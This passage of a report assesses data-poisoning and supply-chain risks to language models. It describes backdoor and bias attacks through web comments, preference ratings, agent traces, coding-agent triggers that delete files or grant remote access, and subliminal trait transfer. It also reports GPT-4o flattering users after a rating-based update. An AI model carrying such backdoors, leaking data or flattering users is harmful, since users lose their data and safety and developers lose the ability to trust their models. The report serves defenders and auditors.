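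The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 *tokens*, or fragments of text, per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest models were therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as the smallest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models.

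Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes an assistant obey harmful requests would be more worrying, but it only becomes apparent after later training has taught the model to refuse them.

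The researchers measured the gibberish by its *perplexity*, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the score by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked about equally well on models of every size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

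The likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text around it. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, which they taught to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model got fewer separate updates from them. A poisoned Pythia scored about as well as the original on standard benchmarks, so those tests would not have exposed it. The count also mattered more than the percentage when the team poisoned the fine-tuning of finished models.

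This is strong evidence that, for models with up to 13 billion weights, an attacker doesn't need proportionally more documents as the dataset grows, while a defender has much more text to search for the same 250. An attacker might also be able to reach far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite Carlini's estimate that frontrunning could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and Wikipedia has millions of articles.

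The evidence about frontier models is weaker. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. That is plausible, since the number needed stayed flat as the training data grew twentyfold, but frontier models train on trillions of tokens and nobody has published the same experiment at that scale. Of the three numbers of documents the team tried, 250 was the smallest that worked for gibberish, so it is not a general threshold. Making a coding agent insert a subtle flaw under particular conditions may take many more examples, a question Souly and colleagues leave open.

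They also didn't demonstrate an attack that survives realistic post-training. In an appendix they report that their pretraining backdoors disappeared during post-training, although they tested this only on smaller models and with a simple form of training. In earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, backdoors that produced gibberish survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights, but most of those that unlocked harmful answers did not. Zhang's team had also poisoned a far larger share of the data, 0.1%. Even without post-training, more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

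### From a comment box to a training set

Souly and colleagues put their 250 documents directly into the dataset. A real attacker would lose most of their documents before they reached it. Graf and colleagues estimated this loss for comments by multiplying the chance that a page accepts comments, the chance that a comment survives text extraction, and the chance that its page then passes the filters.

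Researchers began with 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with poisoned ones, which were short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They ran these copies through the extraction software used for Dolma 3, and 71.9% of the comments survived. Then they applied Dolma 3's filters, which remove pages that are malformed or repetitive, not in English, or low in quality. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages passed all three filters.

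0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). The table shows what happens to them at each stage of the pipeline.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | – | 190,000 |
| The page accepts comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
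| The page passes the rules against malformed and repetitive text | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

Going through 190,000 pages is easier than it sounds, because most of them have no comment box and software can recognise and skip those. The merchant would post only about 6,300 comments. He could also skip pages in other languages, which the English filter would remove whatever he wrote. But many sites make people register before they comment. In a separate sample, Graf and colleagues found that roughly 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. If the merchant used only those, he would have to look through more than 800,000 pages to place the same 6,300 comments.

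Graf and colleagues simulated all of this and posted no poison on real websites, because it could have harmed the people who use them. They tested posting only on their own installation of WordPress, the most common comment system in their sample, with settings that allowed anonymous comments. Real sites have spam filters and moderators, which can't be seen in the saved pages, so much more of the poison could be lost than estimated. The estimate also depends on one set of filters, and another developer's might keep more or less.

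The figure of 250 poisoned documents also may not apply to short comments. The documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged about 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has perhaps 50. This means 250 comments would contain about a thirtieth as much poisoned text, and nobody has shown that this is enough to poison a model.

The filters missed the poison because they score whole pages, so a comment recommending nutmeg under a well-written article about soup mostly passes or fails with the article. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, not much more than the 5.5% that passed with the poison.

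Buying advertisements on other people's pages doesn't get an attacker's text into Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements in any of them. Advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. When a crawler did run them, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text it couldn't read.

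### What survives until people use the model

To test whether comments that got through would affect a model, Graf and colleagues trained five small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text that contained poisoned comments. The comments favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. This planted a preference rather than a backdoor, because there was no trigger. The researchers measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. An unbiased model would do so about 50% of the time.

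The largest model scored 52.5% without poisoned comments, 63.7% when they made up 0.001% of its training tokens, and 71.5% when they made up 0.1%. Graf and colleagues then post-trained the models on clean examples of safe and helpful answers. Among models trained with 0.1% poisoned tokens, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest and less than 15% in the two largest. The largest model's final score was only 2.6 percentage points above that of an unpoisoned model of the same size.

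Post-training removed more of the poison from larger models, but this trend comes from five small models and three pairs of companies, and the differences that remained are too small to extend it with confidence to models a thousand times larger. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that backdoors survived safety training better in larger models, although they planted theirs after pretraining.

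Even the lowest dose was large for an attacker who can only post comments. The 1.3-billion-weight model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments. At the survival rates above, the merchant would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the training set.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the pages. Trigger phrases meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7%, though the answers survived in 70%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would probably remove the trigger "grandmother's Tuesday pan" but leave the praise of nutmeg. The merchant's backdoor would then become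 an open bias, which testers can find more easily.

Graf and colleagues propose other defences. Developers could remove comments before extracting the text, or filter them separately from the article. They could treat pages that accept anonymous posts with more suspicion, and compare successive copies of a page to see what visitors have added. Website owners could help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. Graf and colleagues didn't test these measures, so an assessor should ask a developer which of them it uses and whether it has tested them with planted comments.

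### DeepSeek R1, Grok 4 and the Pravda network

People often cite three cases as evidence that public text has already compromised large models. Two involve Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous security researcher who publishes *jailbreaks* (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules).

Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that in 2025 Pliny backdoored DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China. In their account, he put malicious text in public GitHub repositories, DeepSeek trained on it, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. They cite an article that Pliny co-wrote. He would know what he posted, but he can't see what DeepSeek trained on, and DeepSeek hasn't published R1's training data. The same prompts might have worked even if R1 hadn't been trained on his repositories, since it could simply be easy to jailbreak. If the model had web search on, it could also have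 retrieved his text while answering.

Anyone with enough computing power can test these explanations, because R1's weights are public. A tester could run the model without internet access and try the phrases from the repositories alongside similar phrases that Pliny never published. If only the published phrases worked, training would be the likely cause. The tester could also try the published phrases on a model whose training ended before Pliny posted them. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the case shows only that poisoning through GitHub is plausible.

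The Grok 4 claim comes from Banerjee's earlier essay. He writes that posts on X were so full of Pliny's jailbreaks that a model trained on them learned to drop its safety rules when given little more than Pliny's name. Banerjee calls this an accident and says he knows of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories. This is in tension with what he and Aarne later wrote about DeepSeek.

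Training is a reasonable explanation for Grok's behaviour, because the posts repeatedly paired Pliny's name with jailbreaks. But Grok can also search X while it answers, so it may have looked up his posts and followed them. Banerjee doesn't report a test that would distinguish between these explanations. Outsiders can't run Grok 4 on their own computers with search disconnected, so xAI is in the best position to do such a test.

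The Pravda network is a group of about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles, apparently written more for AI crawlers than for people. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, warned that chatbots were repeating the network's claims, but it didn't release its prompts, so nobody could repeat its test. Banerjee describes a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. Few answers referred to Pravda sites, and almost all of those were responses to narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little.

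That study attributes the problem to such gaps, which it calls *data voids*. A chatbot that searches the web for an obscure claim may find only Pravda's version and repeat it, even if its training data contained none of the network's articles. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. The study doesn't rule this out, but search explains the known answers at least as well. The distinction matters because a developer can block a website from search results in an afternoon, but removing its influence from the weights may require retraining.

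### What publishing the data and the filters changes

Published training data would help outsiders trace anything harmful that a model learned from a public page, though publishing it also helps poisoners. Anyone could search OLMo's data for a suspicious phrase, count the documents that contain it and see which sites they came from. With R1 or Grok 4, only the developer can do this.

Researchers have measured part of that help. Carlini's attacker knew only a dataset's published list of addresses, and from it could work out which domain names to buy and what share of the data he would control. The $60 price therefore measures how much such a list helps an attacker when it lacks hashes.

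There is less evidence on published filters, and it points the other way. Zingg and colleagues conclude from earlier research that an attacker who knows a filter can evade it. Graf and colleagues tested a version of this on Dolma 3's published tools. They had GPT-4.1 write comments containing false or defamatory claims, ran them through a simulation of the whole pipeline, and told GPT-4.1 which had survived so that it could improve the next batch. The share of comments that survived did not rise significantly over successive rounds.

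This fits with filters that grade whole pages, since better wording in one comment barely changes the grade. Publishing filters may still be unsafe, because an attacker could use the same tools to pick pages that already pass and might then need far fewer than 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues didn't measure that, and they say the value of such information to an attacker still needs study. They also expect poisoning to be easier in languages with little text online, where the same number of posts makes up a larger share. That would put a national project such as SpeakLeash at more risk than an English-language one, but they didn't measure this either.

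The benefit to auditors is also unmeasured. Zingg and colleagues doubt that open data does much to expose poisoning, because a few hundred poisoned documents are easy to miss among billions and may look harmless. An attacker can encrypt the harmful behaviour so that only the trigger unlocks it. A reader who did find poisoned documents in a published dataset would struggle to prove who was responsible, because the developer could have planted them or collected them from the web in good faith.

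Searching training data for a known phrase is much easier than searching it for unknown poison, so open data is most useful once somebody has noticed strange behaviour. If R1's training data had been open, outsiders could have checked whether it contained Pliny's text.

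## Assessing contributed datasets, ratings and model-written examples

A malicious web comment has to get through text extraction and several filters, and post-training may then erase most of its effect. Someone who contributes to the post-training data avoids most of these obstacles. Post-training uses much less data, so each example has more influence, and the contributor usually knows what the developer will use it for. An assessor should therefore ask who supplied each part of this data and how much of it any one contributor could have written.

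### Who supplies post-training data

Some of the data consists of *demonstrations*, which the model learns to imitate. For a chatbot, these are questions with good answers. An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks by clicking links, running programs or calling other software. Its demonstrations are usually *traces*, which are step-by-step records of what another agent saw and did. The developer also needs preference data, and tasks with a grader to score the results. The grader may be a program or another model.

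Open projects often ask the public to contribute data. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues had more than 13,500 volunteers write and rate about 161,000 messages. Other projects collect conversations that people share in exchange for free use of a chatbot, or votes from websites where visitors compare two models' answers. Anyone can also upload a dataset to a platform such as Hugging Face.

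Closed developers rely more on paid workers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Developers now also collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers and buy data from specialised vendors, which recruit the workers themselves.

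Open-weight and closed developers can hire the same vendors and download the same public datasets, so comparing data sources is more useful than comparing the two kinds of model. The entries below describe typical cases, and individual projects differ.

| | Volunteers and public votes | Datasets on public platforms | Paid annotators and vendors | User feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity checks** | An email address, or nothing. | An account name for the uploader, and often nothing about the people who wrote the examples. | The vendor knows whom it pays, but workers can share or sell accounts. | An account, and sometimes a payment card. |
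| **Limits per contributor** | The project can set them, but extra accounts get around them. | None. The uploader may have written everything. | The vendor assigns the work, so it can limit each worker's share. | The developer can limit how much each account counts. |
| **Outside inspection** | Anyone, if the project publishes the data. | Anyone. | None. The developer and the vendor can look. | None. The developer can look. |
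| **Confidentiality** | Low. Attackers can read the instructions and often the results. | None. | High, although each worker sees part of the data. | High. Users don't know which ratings the developer uses. |

A vendor can dismiss or sue its workers, and it knows more about them than a volunteer project knows about its contributors. But the developer has to trust the vendor's checks, and outsiders cannot examine the work. Hackers who break into the vendor may also be able to change the data before delivery.

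### Poisoned ratings

A rater has less control over a model than someone who writes demonstrations. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the developer first trains a *reward model* to predict which answers raters prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A malicious rater therefore has to distort the reward model's scores enough to change the language model's behavior.

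Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a backdoor through preference ratings. Their attacker added a trigger word to harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack worked, anyone could add the word to any request and get a harmful answer. They found such a backdoor much harder to plant than earlier ones. The attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or 5,000 in a dataset of 100,000. A volunteer project might not notice 25 accounts contributing 200 each, whereas at a vendor with 40 workers, the attacker would need two of them to spend all their time on the attack.

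The 5% figure comes from models with up to 13 billion weights and 2023 training methods, so it is a poor guide to what a current developer can tolerate. It also rests on the assumption that the attacker cannot influence what the model writes, which chatbot users can do. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues describe a user who asks the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up whenever it picks the false one. After training on this feedback, their models gave the false answer more often, even to people who had not asked for a random choice. The same method made models write code with security flaws. The researchers attacked their own models rather than a public service, so a company that filters its feedback or gives each user little weight may be much safer.

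Ratings from millions of users have changed a large closed model without anyone planning it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun flattering people and agreeing with almost anything. The company later said that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update, even though its effects were obvious once people used it.

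Public leaderboards are open to organised voting. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, which would let an attacker know when to vote for a favourite. In a simulation built on past votes, about a thousand votes were enough to change the rankings. This would not alter any model directly, but developers can also use such votes as preference data, so an attacker who can get fake votes past the site's checks can also get them into that data.

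Models now do much of the rating, and a corrupted grader model is worse than a corrupted volunteer because it may score every answer. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) designed an attack in which the grader gives poisoned rewards to turn the model it is training against the developer. Limits on human contributors would not help against this attack, so the developer has to protect the grader's weights and instructions as carefully as those of the model it plans to release.

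### Three ways to poison an agent

Someone who supplies demonstrations can show the model exactly what to do. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this on agents that could send data to outside servers. Each attack was meant to make the agent work normally until a trigger appeared, and then leak private information about the user or their task.

The researchers used two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. In WebArena, it finds its way around websites. They poisoned the agents at three points:

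- **The traces.** The attacker poses as a data supplier and puts poisoned traces among good ones.
- **The starting model.** The attacker publishes a model that already contains the backdoor, and a developer trains it further on clean data.
- **The environment.** The attacker changes a website or tool that another agent, the *teacher*, uses while it produces traces. Hidden text tells the teacher to leak data. If it obeys, the developer records the leak as a demonstration and trains a smaller agent, the *student*, on it.

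| Point of entry | Poisoned data, τ-Bench | Attack success, τ-Bench | Poisoned data, WebArena | Attack success, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 examples (2.5%) | 97.1% | 454 examples (1%) | 99.1% |
| Starting model | 50%, then clean training | Above 90% | 25%, then clean training | 100% |
| Environment | 200 examples (5%) | 100% | 1,242 examples (2.3%) | 91.7% |

On τ-Bench, the attack's success rose sharply with the number of poisoned traces: 40 had no effect, 80 worked about 1% of the time, and 100 worked almost every time. An audit that removed a quarter of the poisoned traces could therefore leave the agent nearly harmless, but only if the attacker had added barely enough, and a sensible attacker would add more. Larger models were no safer. Poisoning 5% of the data worked almost every time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, but less than half the time on one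 with 3 billion.

The starting-model result uses far more poisoned data, which is realistic because a model's publisher controls all of its training. Boisvert and colleagues then trained the poisoned WebArena agent on a clean version of the same data, and the backdoor still worked every time. They also tried a defence that checks for unusual patterns in how a model's weights have changed. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena ones, so it was unusable.

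The environment attack matters most for someone judging a developer's data, because the attacker never submits anything. A developer could vet every supplier and still collect poisoned traces from a website. Boisvert and colleagues checked whether the student had really learned a backdoor, since the trigger was the same hidden instruction the teacher had followed, and agents sometimes follow such instructions anyway. Before training, the student followed it 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Training on the poisoned traces made this existing weakness far worse, raising the rates to 100% and 91.7%.

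Ordinary quality checks did not detect the poisoning. The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as cleanly trained ones, and more than they had before training, so a developer comparing scores would have thought the data was good. The environment attack on WebArena also got past a filter in which other models scored each trace for quality and discarded the weak ones before training.

Purpose-built screening did little better. The researchers ran the datasets through four *guardrail models*, which look for harmful content, and none caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned traces. AprielGuard had the best result, finding 69.3% of the poisoned traces from the compromised websites without flagging any clean ones. That would leave about 380 of the 1,242. Boisvert and colleagues consider this enough for an attack, because 225 was the smallest number that had any effect in their earlier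 WebArena test. This overstates the evidence a little, since an attack that has some effect may not work reliably, and the earlier test used another kind of trigger. Their case is stronger on τ-Bench, where the best filter would have left 158 poisoned traces and 100 had been enough.

All these agents learned from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of examples of one kind of work. Frontier developers mix many more kinds of data, and nobody outside those companies knows whether 100 bad traces would matter in their training. The experiment is close to what a small company does when it adapts an open-weight model to its own customer service.

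### Poisoned coding agents

Coding agents are attractive targets because they run commands on their users' computers. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make such agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Northeastern University and Microsoft, measures such an attack in detail. Three of these researchers also worked on the blog post.

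The attack begins with poisoned traces. The trigger is a phrase in something the agent reads while it works, such as a file in a code repository, so the user doesn't have to type anything unusual. The agent then deletes the user's files, leaks the commands the user types, or gives the attacker remote access to the computer. In the last two cases, it also completes the user's task.

Syros and colleagues trained two open-weight Qwen 3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on solved coding tasks. They added poisoned traces equal to 25% or 50% of the number of clean ones. Each poisoned trace had a harmless twin that lacked the trigger, which taught the model to behave normally without it. With the twins included in the total, poisoned traces made up a sixth or a quarter of the dataset.

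| Poison compared with clean traces | Success on tasks like those in training | Success in unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50% | 86–100% | 84–95% |

An attack can therefore succeed nearly every time in the setting where the model learned it and fail about half the time elsewhere. The test tasks in *Malice in Agentland* came from the same benchmarks as the training data, so the small numbers of poisoned traces that worked there may not be enough in an unfamiliar setting. The studies used different models and tasks, though, and a direct comparison would need one experiment that varied both the amount of poison and the setting.

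The backdoor also depended on the agent's written reasoning. In the poisoned traces, the agent mentioned the trigger and the harmful command in the notes it wrote before acting. When Syros and colleagues removed these remarks, the backdoor's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger. Auditors could therefore search a dataset's reasoning for such remarks. This search may not remain effective, because on familiar tasks the larger model still learned the backdoor without the remarks, and much larger models might learn it on unfamiliar ones too.

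Poisoning also made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have deterred users. To repair this, the researchers trained the models further, rewarding them for solving clean tasks. The smaller model's score on a test of work in a computer terminal fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after the attack, then rose to 35.6% after the extra training. The attack's success rate also rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model's scores recovered less consistently. A developer who trains on a poisoned dataset, notices a drop in quality and fixes it in the usual way could therefore end up with a capable agent that still has the backdoor.

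Few contributors could supply a quarter of a dataset or choose how the developer trains on it. The results apply best to someone who publishes a whole dataset or a fine-tuned model for others to use, and less well to one rogue worker among hundreds.

### Subliminal learning

Model-written examples can carry a trait that no reader could find, whereas everything described so far leaves something in the data that a careful reader might notice. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers and trained another copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model named the owl 12% of the time, and the copy trained on the numbers did so more than 60% of the time. Worse traits, including a tendency to give harmful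 advice, passed on in the same way.

The teacher and student have to start from the same base model, or from nearly identical ones. Giving the teacher a trait slightly changes how it produces everything, including numbers. When a student with the same starting weights is trained to imitate those numbers, its weights tend to change in similar ways, so it picks up the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a simple version of this. If both models start from the same weights and the teacher has changed only slightly, one small step of imitation on any examples moves the student closer to the teacher's trait, or at least no further away. A student with different starting weights would need different changes to copy the numbers, and those changes have no particular connection with the trait. When the researchers paired unrelated models, the trait usually did not transfer.

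Someone assessing a model trained on another model's output should therefore ask which base model each came from. A shared brand doesn't show that they have the same base, because models of different sizes in one family usually have different starting weights.

The need for a shared base model affects open and closed models differently. Anyone can download an open-weight base model, train a copy to favour nutmeg, and publish a dataset of arithmetic problems that the copy has solved. Any project that trains the same base model on that dataset could pick up the trait. Outsiders have no copy of a closed model's starting weights, but its developer does, and may train new models on text written by older ones. If an insider or a poisoned dataset has given an older model a hidden trait, its harmless-looking output could pass the trait to a successor with the same base.

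Many open-weight models are trained on answers written by closed ones, and a closed developer can use an open-weight model to write, rewrite or grade its examples. Subliminal learning is unlikely to pass on a trait when the two models have different base models, but the visible content of the examples still can. If a closed model recommends nutmeg in every soup, an open-weight model that imitates its recipes will learn to do the same. The open-weight developer may publish the recipes, but outsiders can't examine the closed model that wrote them.

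A more determined attacker could design the examples for a particular model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who obtains a model's weights partway through training, gives a copy a secret loyalty, and then searches for innocent-looking examples that would make the original more like the copy if it were trained on them. With a closed model, the attacker would have to be an insider or steal the weights. A fully open project that publishes checkpoints while training continues would give everyone the same opportunity. Nobody has shown that this works for anything as complicated as a secret loyalty, and Forethought treats it as an open question. It suggests that developers take extra care with data created during a training run and use it only after tracing and vetting its source.

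### What a random check can find

The simplest audit is to read some of the data. Suppose a dataset contains 250 poisoned examples and an auditor reads 1,000 chosen at random. If the dataset has *N* examples, the chance that her sample includes at least one poisoned example is about

1 − (1 − 250/*N*)^1000

If 250 examples in a dataset of 100,000 are poisoned, an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one. With 250 poisoned documents among a billion web documents, the same sample gives her about a 0.025% chance, and she would have to read ten million documents, again about 1% of the data, to get back to 92%. Souly and colleagues found, for models of up to 13 billion parameters, that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the dataset, so the share the auditor must read stays about the same and the number grows with the dataset.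 Reading a random sample is therefore worthwhile for post-training data but nearly useless for web text.

She might read a poisoned example without recognising it. In the smaller dataset, her sample would contain 2.5 poisoned examples on average. If she recognised one in ten, her chance of catching any would drop from 92% to about 22%, and she would have to read 10,000 examples to get back to 92%.

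An automated screener could read every example, but false alarms become a problem. Among the customer-service traces, AprielGuard flagged 4.3% of the directly poisoned ones and 6.3% of the clean ones. At those rates, it would catch about 11 of the 250 poisoned examples in the full set of 100,000 and raise about 6,300 false alarms. Even a perfect reader would detect nothing in lists of numbers generated by a model with a preference for owls, because no single example is wrong.

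Publishing a post-training dataset lets many people divide the work of reading it. A hundred volunteers could read a dataset of 100,000 examples if each read a different 1,000. A closed developer can pay people to do the same, and its customers can ask whether it does.

### Limiting what one contributor can do

Reading the data may not reveal poisoning, so a developer should also limit how much any one contributor can add and keep the ability to remove their contributions later.

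*Contributor limits* cap each person's share, but they work only as well as the project's identity checks. If a project accepts at most 20 traces from each person, the nutmeg merchant would need five accounts to submit the 100 traces that worked on τ-Bench. That is a small obstacle if an account takes only an email address, but a serious one if the project checks identity documents. Limits also need to cover sources that aren't people, so in the environment attack the relevant limit is how many traces may come from one website or tool.

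*Overlapping ratings* give the same comparison to several raters and keep the majority's choice. If the merchant controls 5% of the raters and a project assigns three at random to each comparison, he has at least two of the three in only 0.7% of cases:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

This helps most when honest raters agree, such as that an assistant shouldn't explain how to poison a guest, and much less on matters of taste. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and whenever two honest raters disagree, the merchant casts the deciding vote. He could therefore promote nutmeg far more easily than plant the jailbreak that Rando and Tramèr tested. Random assignment is essential, because a rater who can choose comparisons will use all his accounts to rate the same ones.

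*Hidden test questions* are comparisons to which the developer already knows the right answer. They catch people who click at random and automated accounts that do the work badly. A good score is evidence of diligence but not of honesty, because a careful attacker can answer honestly except when the trigger appears. A test question would catch this attacker only if it contained the trigger, which the developer doesn't know.

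*Records by contributor* let the developer remove everything that came from one bad source. They need to link each person's work to an account that the vendor or project can identify. For a trace written by a model, they also need to list the websites and tools the model used. Public datasets often lose this information when they are merged. Fully open projects also have to protect volunteers' privacy, which they can do by publishing a code in place of each name. A vendor may keep the records to itself, so the developer should make sure the contract gives it access.

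Forethought thinks tamper-proof records of all training data are an important part of the best defence against secret loyalties, and suspects that the leading companies don't yet have them. It describes its note as rough and gives no evidence about particular companies, so an assessor should ask the developer directly whether it has such records.

*Training with and without a source* tests whether a supplier's data has changed the model. The developer trains two copies, one without that supplier's data, and compares how they behave. If only the copy trained on a merchant's recipes praises nutmeg, the recipes are the cause. This works even for subliminal learning, where the examples look innocent, provided that the test copies have the same base model as the real one and the developer asks them about nutmeg.

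Comparing copies of a model trained with and without a supplier's data is much less effective against backdoors, because both copies behave the same until the trigger appears. Average scores can even mislead the developer. The poisoned traces in *Malice in Agentland* improved the agent's ordinary work, so leaving them out would have looked like a mistake. The developer could also run both copies on the suspected supplier's own examples, which may contain the trigger, and look for unusually large differences. Some difference is normal because one copy has already seen those examples, so the developer needs to make the same comparison for suppliers it trusts. Training a pair of models for every supplier is expensive, so a developer with hundreds of suppliers could leave out whole groups first and divide only the groups that make a difference.

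## Assessing outside code, research and computing power

Poisoned data can change a model only if the model trains on it, but outside code can do harm as soon as a developer runs it. The code has the permissions of the machine it runs on, so it might steal passwords from a programmer's laptop, or could change the model if it runs on a machine that can write to the training data or the checkpoints. An assessor should therefore find out where each outside contribution runs and who reviews it beforehand.

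| Contribution | Who reviews it | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Software packages** | The package's maintainers, and the developer if it reads what it installs. | The machine that runs the package and any passwords stored there. It can reach the weights only if that machine or those passwords can. |
| **Changes to a training project** | The project's reviewers, before they accept the change. | The weights, once the project trains with the change. |
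| **Tests and training environments** | The staff who choose them. | A training environment shapes the weights through the scores it gives. A test influences only which checkpoint the developer picks, unless its questions end up in the training data. |
| **Donated computing power** | Mostly automatic checks. | Either examples that the model will train on or the weights themselves, depending on the design. |

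### Packages that both kinds of developer use

A *package* is software that programmers install instead of writing their own. Closed and open-weight developers use many of the same packages, often from PyPI, a public library of packages for the programming language Python. One package may need dozens of others, which the installer fetches automatically. OWASP warns that some of this software prepares data or runs the training, so a malicious package could access the training data or the weights.

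PyTorch is a package for building and training models. In December 2022, somebody uploaded a package to the public library PyPI with the same name as a component that PyTorch kept in its own library. The standard installer gave priority to PyPI's copy, so people who installed PyTorch's nightly build, an experimental version released daily, got the fake component. According to PyTorch, it could send out login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It was available for about five days, but it ran only when a program used that component, and users of the stable version never received it.

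Two years later, attackers got into the automated system that builds Ultralytics, a popular AI package, and added code that made users' computers mine cryptocurrency. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traced the first bad releases to the build system's temporary storage, so the attackers didn't have to change the source code. These releases carried valid *provenance records*, which are signed statements of which project and build system produced a package. The attackers published later releases with an old password that the project had never cancelled. Those had no provenance records, which helped investigators spot them.

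### LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM is a package that connects programs to many companies' language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions that stole passwords, login keys and cloud credentials. They had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that LiteLLM's build system didn't pin Trivy to a specific version, and ran it in an environment that held the passwords for publishing new releases. They believe that a compromised copy of Trivy exposed those passwords. The attackers then uploaded their versions directly to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

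LiteLLM's leaders say the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's longer time is more plausible. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or at most about 2,000 times a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only about 80,000 downloads even if every install had used a bad version.

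One of the victims was Mercor, a company that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM and called itself one of thousands of affected companies (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to unconfirmed reports, this included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Mercor declined to say whether anyone had accessed customer or contractor data, according to TechInformed.

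All of these claims concern theft, and nobody has reported that the attackers changed any data. Theft from a data vendor can still help a later poisoning attack, because an attacker who knows what a developer is buying can write examples that fit in. If the stolen credentials included write access, the attackers could also have edited datasets before Mercor delivered them. A customer could rule this out by comparing its deliveries with hashes that Mercor made before the breach and stored where the attackers couldn't reach them. Without such hashes, the customer would have to either trust the data or stop using it.

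### The Miasma worm

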